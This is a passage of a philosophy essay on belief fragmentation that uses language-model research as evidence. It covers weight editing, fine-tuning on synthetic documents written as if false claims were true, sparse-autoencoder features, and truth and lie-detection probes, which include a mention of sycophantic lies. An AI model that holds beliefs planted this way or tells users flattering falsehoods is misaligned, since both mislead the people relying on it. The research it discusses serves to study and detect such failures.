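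One way to change a fact in a language model is to alter the weights that seem to store it. These edits often leave the fact's consequences unchanged. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit makes Carol Alice's father, but the model still names Rose, who isn't married to Carol, as Alice's mother. *SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 edits of facts about well-known subjects. Some questions use a different name for the subject, some ask about the edit's logical consequences, and some require combining the new fact with another in one of two ways.

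| Method | Another name for the subject | Logical consequences | First type of combination | Second type of combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 13% | 19% | 26% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 21% | 48% | 0% |
| SUIT | 100% | 26% | 50% | 0% |

With the two better methods, the new fact was always available under another name but usually didn't change what followed from it. (Since all three methods scored exactly zero in the last column, the test questions may be partly to blame.)

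Altering a few weights is more like operating on someone's brain than telling them something, so it would be hasty to conclude that the consequences are in other fragments. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared such edits with a method closer to ordinary learning, in which they fine-tuned a model on 40,000 artificial documents written as if a false claim were true. They used 24 claims and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

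One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. After training on the documents, the model's answers usually fit the false claims, except when a claim was wildly implausible. AlphaEdit, which alters weights directly, mostly failed to produce such answers. So how much changes along with a fact depends on the method used to insert it, and an updating test has to specify that method before we can use it to determine which beliefs belong to the same fragment.

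One of their implausible claims was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The trained model used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated it. This is close to Lewis's case, because the model gives two incompatible answers about the same thing, depending on the task, and each answer could guide further work. An access table with one row for solving problems and another for criticizing texts would describe it well.

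Lewis resolved the conflict as soon as he brought his beliefs together, but more reasoning had little effect on the models. Slocum and colleagues gave six false claims to a different model, Qwen3-32B, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Its answers seldom departed from the claims, even when its reasoning included the truth. In one case, the reasoning included the common advice to bake at 350 degrees, but the final answer was still 450.

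### Features that are active together

To apply the co-activation criterion to a network, we need to know which pieces of information are active in it. The activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list often has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite this list as a sum of a few "features":

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

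Here x is the original list and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and the a in front of it is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the patterns, together called a dictionary, so that they reproduce x accurately with nearly all the a's at zero. People can interpret many of the resulting features, such as one that is active when the text contains computer code. The researchers choose the size of the dictionary and how many features may be active at once.

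*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) groups features by counting how often each pair is active together, turning the counts into a similarity score, and applying a standard clustering method to the scores. It tries five similarity scores, which can give very different results. Suppose that in 1,000 passages of text, feature A is active in 500 and feature B in 50, always along with A. Features C and D are each active in 50 passages, but never in the same one.

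| Score | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Jaccard | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dice | 0.18 | 0 |
| Overlap | 1.00 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.23 | −0.05 |

Simple matching makes C and D the more similar pair, because it also counts the many passages in which neither is active. Yet all five scores yielded a group of features related to code and mathematics, which is good evidence that the group doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of score. The phi score did best at predicting which features have similar patterns, so features that are active together also tend to be represented in related ways.

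The clustering method, spectral clustering, requires someone to specify the number of groups. To count joint occurrences, someone must also decide how much text counts as one occasion, the same problem that arose with the gardener's weeks.

Even a perfectly stable group of this kind might not be a fragment. Features for code and mathematics are grouped by subject, whereas Lewis's fragments separate beliefs about the same street. A feature is also not a fact, since the feature for computer code is active whenever the model processes code, regardless of which facts about programming the model is using.

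### Do all truths look alike inside a network?

Researchers can use truth probes to apply the format criterion. A linear probe uses a single direction in a network's activity to separate true statements from false ones. If a probe trained on statements about geography also works on statements about history, the network apparently represents truth the same way in both subjects. Researchers usually report the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. This figure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. A figure near 0 means that the probe separates the statements well but ranks false ones above true ones.

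Studies differ widely on how well probes carry over from one subject or task to another. *Rift* (2026) trains probes to detect lies in one subject (geography, science or history) and tests them on the other two. All six scores are 1.000, but each subject had only 12 facts, and the probes may have picked up the surface form of the responses instead of anything about lying. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained on simple factual statements do better on exam questions than probes trained on exam questions. By contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes generally don't carry over from one task to another, and that most of their directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

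"Nearly" is used loosely here, because the cutoff for the similarity score is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The angle between two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost always much closer to 90 degrees. Two probes with a similarity of 0.4 would therefore count as different, even though they are far more similar than expected by chance.

Researchers disagree partly because they examine different layers and use different methods. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored close to 0 because they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. By the format criterion, a statement and its negation would be in different fragments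 at layer 4 and in the same fragment a few layers later.

The choice of training examples matters just as much. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five types of truth work well on the others but miss sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types at once works on all of them. So the types share a direction but also have narrower ones that they don't share, and the training examples determine which a probe finds. The study also finds that sycophantic lies are closer to the other types in models that haven't yet been trained to be chatbots, so that training apparently increases the separation.

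If the shared direction counts as a common format, the criterion gives too few fragments, as it does for people. A model could mark the facts about Russ and Hay as true in the same way and still be unable to combine them.

### Finding the same features twice

Any division of features into fragments also depends on whether the features are the right units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give two reasons to doubt that they are. A small dictionary is incomplete, because a larger one contains features it misses. But features in the larger one often break down into combinations of features from the smaller one, so they aren't basic units. A feature for Einstein, for example, might be a combination of features for physics and fame. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for basic units in another way or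 choose the dictionary size that suits their task. Elga and Rayo similarly say that different purposes might call for different access tables.

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features, because training starts from random numbers, which depend on a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same model and data, and found that different seeds had only 30 percent of their features in common. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the model's activity, not a list of what the model uses.

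The share of features that are stable across seeds also depends on how many may be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with a billion tokens of training text, about 64 percent of features were stable when the limit was 64, about 56 percent when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. A single autoencoder is enough to predict fairly well which features will recur, so the instability isn't random.

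Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more encouraging interpretation. Most of the success in reproducing the network's activity and predictions came from stable features, while the unstable ones responded mainly to rare details of wording. Each unstable feature was hard to find twice, but together they occupied regions of the network's activity that did recur. Similarly, one surveyor may describe positions in a flat field by distances north and east, and another by distances northeast and northwest. Both are describing the same field, and nothing about it favors either pair of axes.

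If this is right, a network could divide determinately into regions without having a determinate list of features in each one. A defender of fragments could accept that. But deciding whether two features from different seeds are "the same" requires a standard of similarity, and fewer features would count as stable under a stricter standard.

Explanations of how a network uses its information have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical tasks so that they could list and test every candidate explanation. For example, "A or B, but not both" is equivalent to "A without B, or B without A", so a network that computes it correctly could be following either recipe. They found that examining the network's internal activity didn't settle which explanation was right. Several different parts of a network could reproduce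 its behavior, and one part could fit several incompatible recipes. All of these explanations passed the usual tests.

Locating information by removing parts is even harder in larger networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which examines the question in language models, describes earlier findings that when researchers disable one component, others may take over its function. A model that still recalls a fact after losing a component may therefore have relied on that component before.

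### Prompts as access conditions

Jack's one success in the garden might have been a fluke, and asking him again wouldn't settle it, because the first question might have jogged his memory. Repeatable tests remove this difficulty for language models. A model with fixed weights starts each new conversation in the same state, so researchers can measure how often it answers a given prompt correctly as precisely as they like. They still have to decide which prompts count as different conditions.

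One of Subramani's questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. It identified the inventor as the person a capital city's airport is named after. Some versions of the question identified the city more directly than others.

| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
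| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

If the answer counts as available when Astra gets it right at least half the time, it is available under three of these prompts. With a threshold of 65 percent, it is available under two, and with a threshold of 90 percent, only one. The middle two scores come from 35 and 31 successes in 50 attempts, a gap too small to show that the prompts differ in their effect. More attempts could show whether they do, but they wouldn't settle whether a difference of a few points makes the prompts separate conditions.

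Treating every prompt as its own condition would make the access table useless. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts. Merging rows with the same contents wouldn't shorten the table much, because almost any change to a prompt slightly alters the probabilities of the answers. Deciding how finely to divide Jack's conditions raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

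Some ways of grouping prompts are much better than others. For facts that GPT-3 learned with the description first, almost any threshold would separate prompts that gave the description from prompts that gave the name. English and Persian prompts separate less cleanly, because the score on Persian prompts rises gradually with how often a subject occurs in English text.

Grouping prompts by question, as Hoek's account suggests, would put together many prompts that differ only in wording. But it would also put together the versions of each of Greenblatt's two-step questions with and without the numbers from 1 to 300, since the question is the same either way. The table would then not show the improvement that the numbers produced.

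## Whether there must be one correct division

The five criteria can disagree about the same two beliefs, and it isn't obvious that one of them has to be right. For example, Egan describes a friend from graduate school who was watching a movie when a power cut turned off the television. The friend went upstairs to check their email, despite knowing that the computer needed electricity too.

### Scoring the power cut

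Two of the friend's beliefs matter most: that the house has no power (*outage*) and that the computer won't work without it (*computer*).

On the access criterion, *outage* is available when the friend decides what to do next, since they give up on the movie, but *computer* is not, since they would otherwise stay downstairs. Both are available a minute later, in front of the dead computer, and both would have been available if someone had asked whether a computer works during a power cut. The friend's access table therefore has at least two rows with different contents, so one fragment contains both beliefs and another contains *outage* without *computer*.

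Whether the two beliefs meet the joint-use criterion depends on where the friend's thinking starts. The friend would have combined them at once if asked about the computer, but didn't when thinking of their email. A processing limit of the kind that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes is a less natural explanation here, because the deduction is very short and the friend had time for it on the walk upstairs, yet stayed mistaken until a new cue came.

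Egan doesn't mention the format of either belief. People can easily put both into words, and Egan says that going upstairs wasn't a reflex or an automatic routine, so the beliefs probably have the same format.

Co-activation is harder to judge, because *outage* was only minutes old and had no history of being active with other beliefs. A record of earlier power cuts might help, but Egan describes only one power cut. Even the score for that evening depends on what counts as an occasion. If the whole evening is one occasion, both beliefs were active on it and their Jaccard score is 1. If the decision and the discovery are separate occasions, *outage* was active on both and *computer* on only one, so the score is 0.5.

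Egan gives two slightly different accounts of storage and updating. In the first, only some of the friend's fragments include the information that the television and the computer share a power source. In the second, the friend added the news of the power cut to a fragment about the television but not to the one that contains *computer*. The first account allows one fragment to contain both beliefs from the start, whereas on the second no fragment contains both until the friend reaches the computer. Both accounts explain the trip upstairs, but so does supposing that the friend has a single store of beliefs and didn't search it for anything about computers.

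| Criterion | Do *outage* and *computer* share a fragment? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access | In one of two fragments | How finely to divide the situations |
| Joint use | Yes, if a question may prompt the inference | Which prompts count |
| Format | Probably | How the friend represents each belief |
| Co-activation | Unclear | Other power cuts, and what counts as an occasion |
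| Storage and updating | Unclear | Where the friend stored the news |

All five are compatible with the fact that *computer* didn't guide the friend up the stairs. More observations would settle some of what remains open. If the friend would also have tried a lamp upstairs but not one beside the television, they may have stored the news by room, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory suggests. If they would have tried anything except the television, the news probably updated only their beliefs about the television. But no observation could settle which prompts count for joint use, because that depends on what sharing a fragment means.

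### Dispositions and structures

The disagreement is partly about what a fragment is. In a 2023 review of the collection by Borgoni and colleagues, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz finds a deep divide between two families of views. Dispositionalists, including Elga and Rayo, hold that having fragments is just being disposed to act in a pattern best explained by more than one set of beliefs. Representationalists, such as Bendaña and Mandelbaum, hold that a fragment is a psychologically real entity.

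Aronowitz argues that each side asks questions the other can't formulate. Bendaña and Mandelbaum want to know when new fragments form. In Aronowitz's example, someone sees a chart of pastries in a Portuguese class and stores it separately from everything else they know about pastries. This is an event in the person's mind, and it can happen even if nothing on the chart contradicts what they already believed. A dispositionalist finds fragments only where parts of a person's behavior conflict, and the conflict may not begin at any particular moment. Egan asks what should stop a theorist from adding fragments until the fragments merely redescribe behavior. According to Aronowitz, this question is ill posed for representationalists, because they think the number of fragments is a fact about the person's mind.

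So a representationalist can ask whether the friend had stored *computer* separately before the storm, whereas a dispositionalist can ask only whether the friend was already liable to make this kind of mistake.

Aronowitz also doubts that fragments should account for every difference between situations. In another of Egan's examples, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether the name was Gretl. Egan holds that both questions require the same information. Aronowitz replies that the second question is easier for anyone because it supplies a name, so the difference between Lucille's answers is partly due to the questions. The dead computer likewise gives Egan's friend new evidence that there is no power upstairs, so some of what changes then may be ordinary learning.

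### Letting the architecture decide

A realist about architecture thinks that the structures in which the mind stores information determine its fragments. On this view, the disagreement over the power cut is no more troubling than any other conflict in evidence, because what the friend can recall and combine is evidence about how their memory is organized.

This view could explain what the friend did rather than just restate it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that anyone who thinks the mind processes stored information must ask how that information is organized, whether or not they call it "belief". In *The Rational Indispensability Argument for Realism*, Piotr Kozak gives a more general argument for realism about beliefs, which is that norms of rationality can influence how people reason only if beliefs are real causes. If so, *outage* and *computer* must each be real, but the argument doesn't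 settle how they are grouped.

Complete knowledge of the architecture might not settle how many fragments the friend has either. Suppose a diagram of the friend's memory showed a single store with two search routes. A search that starts from ways to spend an evening finds *outage* but not *computer*, while one that starts from appliances finds both. Someone who identifies fragments with stores would count one, and would have to say that the friend isn't fragmented about the power cut. Someone who identifies fragments with search routes would count two, even if they both agreed about every detail of the diagram. We can say that a person simply has however many fragments they have only if we've already decided which structures to count.

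### The best interpretation of a person

Interpretationists instead hold that people believe whatever the best interpretation of them as a whole attributes to them. Elga and Rayo mention this as one way to be a realist about access tables. There would be a single objective fact about which table represents the friend, and a process of "radical interpretation" would determine it. They take this idea from a 1974 paper by Lewis on how the facts about a person could determine what the person believes and wants. They would add two requirements of their own to Lewis's principles for choosing an interpretation, that a table account for as much as possible and that it remain systematic.

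Williams, in *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, develops a similar view in more detail. Williams starts from the idea that our beliefs commit us to whatever follows from them. Suppose Ada believes the axioms of arithmetic but also believes, on bad testimony, that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The axioms imply the theorem, so her beliefs are inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from inconsistent beliefs, so she would be committed to every absurdity. Williams avoids this by adding a relation of "co-belief" that holds between some of a person's beliefs. Beliefs create commitments together only if the person co-believes them, and fragments are the largest clusters of co-believed claims.

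An example adapted from Rayo shows what co-belief is meant to explain. Harry and Sally each believe that their patio is square, that one side is 8 meters long, that another is 7 meters long, and that its area is 49 square meters. Both buy 49 square meters of paving. Harry buys 28 meters of fencing, the right amount for a 7-meter square. Sally buys 30 meters, the right amount for an 8-by-7-meter rectangle. Listing their beliefs can't explain the difference, because the lists are identical. Williams explains it by saying that Sally co-believes the two lengths, while Harry co-believes that the patio is square and that one side is 7 meters long.

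These purchases determine only part of each division. Sally's fragment with the two lengths can't include her belief about the area, since a rectangle measuring 8 by 7 has an area of 56 square meters. It also can't include her belief that the patio is square. But those two beliefs are consistent with each other, and she would have bought the same things whether or not she co-believed them. Harry's belief about the area is consistent with the two beliefs he relied on to buy fencing, and he would have bought the same paving even if he had kept that belief in a separate fragment.

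Williams allows that several interpretations may be equally correct. One could then treat as settled only what is common to all of them, such as that Sally's beliefs about the two lengths belong to the same fragment. For some other pairs of beliefs, there would be no determinate answer about whether they share a fragment.

A more serious difficulty is saying what makes an interpretation the best. For Williams, it is the one that best rationalizes how a person is disposed to act in light of their experience. But adding fragments makes a person's actions easier to rationalize. If we gave people a new fragment for each mistake, they would never act unreasonably given the beliefs in the fragment that guided them. Williams says we need a theory of how imperfectly rational people use their beliefs, but doesn't provide one. Such a theory would have to specify how much each extra fragment counts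 against an interpretation, which Elga and Rayo's requirements also leave open.

Interpretation may also depend on architecture. *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021) explains that, for Williams, each core belief requires a distinct inner state that can recur. Facts about the friend's memory could therefore rule out some interpretations of the power cut. But the interpretationist would then face some of the realist's questions, such as what makes two inner states distinct.

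The choice of division affects how we judge the friend. On Williams's account, the friend had to co-believe *outage* and *computer* to be committed to believing that the computer wouldn't work. We can still criticize them if they didn't, because Williams thinks people should generally combine perfectly compatible fragments. If the fragments badly contradicted each other, suspending judgment might be the best response.

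### Choosing fragments for a purpose

On Elga and Rayo's other option, a theorist proposes a table and judges it by how fruitful it is, without making any claim about which table a person really has. *Idealization in epistemology* (Greco 2023) defends this attitude for epistemology in general, arguing that idealized models are probably the best that epistemologists can build. *Daniel Greco’s Idealization in Epistemology* (Roussos 2024) describes Greco's "modest modeler" as someone who works with a collection of partial models and doesn't expect to unify them.

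Economists often work this way, and their models still explain things. A fragmented model of belief can also be useful without being uniquely correct. Elga and Rayo apply expected utility to the choice of what to think about next. In the resulting theory, rational people must be logically competent and must often think in ways that make their minds more unified, but they needn't know every logical truth. This result doesn't require each person to have only one correct access table.

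Greco goes further. As Thorstad explains in a review of Greco's book, also titled *Idealization in epistemology*, Greco would model Lewis as having a single, consistent set of beliefs at any one time. Which set depends on the modeler's purposes. Someone explaining why Lewis takes Nassau Street to run east would choose one set, and someone explaining why he takes the railroad to run north would choose another. Greco deliberately doesn't specify when each set guides Lewis, because doing so would bring back ordinary fragments.

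Thorstad objects that if there is a true fact about Lewis's state of mind, we should hope to do better than a pair of inconsistent descriptions. Roussos also sees a kind of anti-realism about mental states in Greco's view, but thinks modest modelers needn't accept it.

The power cut shows why one might want both descriptions in the same model. We attribute to the friend one set of beliefs on which the computer will probably work, to explain the trip upstairs, and another on which it won't, to explain why they would say "Yeah, duh" if asked whether it needs electricity. We need both sets to explain why the friend felt foolish, because they already had the information that should have kept them downstairs. A model that replaces the first set with the second describes someone who learns that the computer won't work, and that person would be surprised rather than embarrassed.

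Evaluating people raises a similar problem. Thorstad points out that many philosophers think rationality requires coherent attitudes. If there is no fact about whether someone's attitudes are coherent, it is unclear how we could criticize them for being incoherent. A less radical modeler could avoid both problems by keeping several rows in the friend's access table at once and letting the purpose affect only how finely to divide them.

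### Doing without fragments

If nothing about the friend favors one division, an eliminativist will conclude that fragments explain nothing. We say that the friend didn't use *computer* because it was in another fragment, but our only reason for putting it there is that they didn't use it. Norby makes this objection to fragments in general, and *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* presents it as one side of a dilemma.

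The complaint seems right if we consider only the power cut. It's simpler to say that the friend knew the computer needed electricity but didn't think of it. Fragments become useful when many beliefs come and go together, as they did for the Australian fire commanders, whose predictions followed one rule for wildfires and another for back burns. We can't tell from one evening whether the friend's beliefs also come and go together.

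Eliminativism about beliefs has lost most of its support. According to the introduction to *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of Studia Semiotyczne about a book by the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, this is mainly because we seem to need the concept of belief in both everyday life and the sciences of the mind. That reason doesn't apply to fragments, since people got by without the concept of a fragment for a long time.

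Posłajko defends a milder position, that beliefs exist but aren't real. On his view, it's true that people have beliefs, just as it's true that some things are chairs, but neither beliefs nor chairs form a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature independently of our classifications. Likewise, it could be true that the friend has two fragments even if fragments aren't a natural kind. Witold Hensel, another contributor to the issue, doubts that natural kinds are the right test, because strict definitions of a natural kind make it nearly impossible to refute the claim that beliefs are one, while looser definitions admit groupings that depend partly on convention.

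### Predictions that depend on a purpose

The eliminativist's conclusion doesn't follow if a division can serve a particular purpose and still explain something. Suppose a housemate watches the friend through several more power cuts. The friend never tries the television or the lamp beside it, but always tries the computer and the lamp upstairs. The housemate then tells the friend that the computer gets its power from the house. In the next power cut, the friend doesn't try the computer but still tries the upstairs lamp.

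Before the reminder, someone who wanted to predict what the friend would try should have grouped the computer with the upstairs lamp, and expected the friend to try an upstairs fan as well. But someone deciding which reminders to give should separate the computer from the lamp, and expect that a reminder about the fan wouldn't stop the friend from trying the lamp either. Both predictions could be wrong, because the purpose determines only which question we ask about the friend, and the answer depends on the friend's dispositions.

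A purpose can also supply a missing threshold. In the extended version of Jack's case, a second row in his access table accounts for 12 more occasions than the first row alone, a third row for 3 more, and a fourth for 1 more. Suppose an engineer is programming a phone to remind Jack of his neighbors' names. If each row takes two minutes to program and each further occasion it covers saves a minute, the table should have three rows. If each row takes five minutes, the table should have two. In each case the engineer has a good reason for the number, but the reason isn't about Jack's mind, so the division is still arbitrary as a description of him.

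### Counting birds-of-paradise

Biologists have long used different definitions of a species for different purposes. The biological species concept, which Ernst Mayr made influential, defines a species as a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with other groups. One version of the phylogenetic concept defines it as the smallest group with a shared ancestry that biologists can tell apart from others by some inherited trait. These definitions can give very different totals. Biologists using the first had recognized about 40 species of birds-of-paradise. Joel Cracraft applied the second in 1992 and counted about 90. In 2004, Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues found that phylogenetic definitions gave 48 percent more species than other definitions across many kinds of organisms.

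Like joint use, interbreeding can fail to be transitive. Populations of *Ensatina* salamanders form a ring around California's Central Valley. Neighboring populations interbreed around most of the ring, but where its two ends meet in Southern California, the salamanders rarely or never do. Biologists therefore can't always use interbreeding to sort populations into separate groups.

Species are still useful in explanations. Interbreeding helps explain how a new gene spreads, while shared ancestry helps explain why two birds have the same unusual feather. In 1984, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that biologists have different interests and so need several species concepts. Marc Ereshefsky agreed in 1992 that there are several kinds of unit, but suggested dropping the word "species" and giving each kind its own name. Philosophers could do the same with "fragment", and speak separately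 of stores, rows of an access table, and sets of beliefs that a person can use together.

But biologists can test for interbreeding by looking at genes, without first observing whatever the species is supposed to explain. An access table comes from the same kind of behavior it is supposed to explain, so only its predictions about new situations can test it. Separate stores in memory would be more like separate gene pools, but psychologists don't yet have a comparable way to tell whether the friend has two stores or searched a single store badly.
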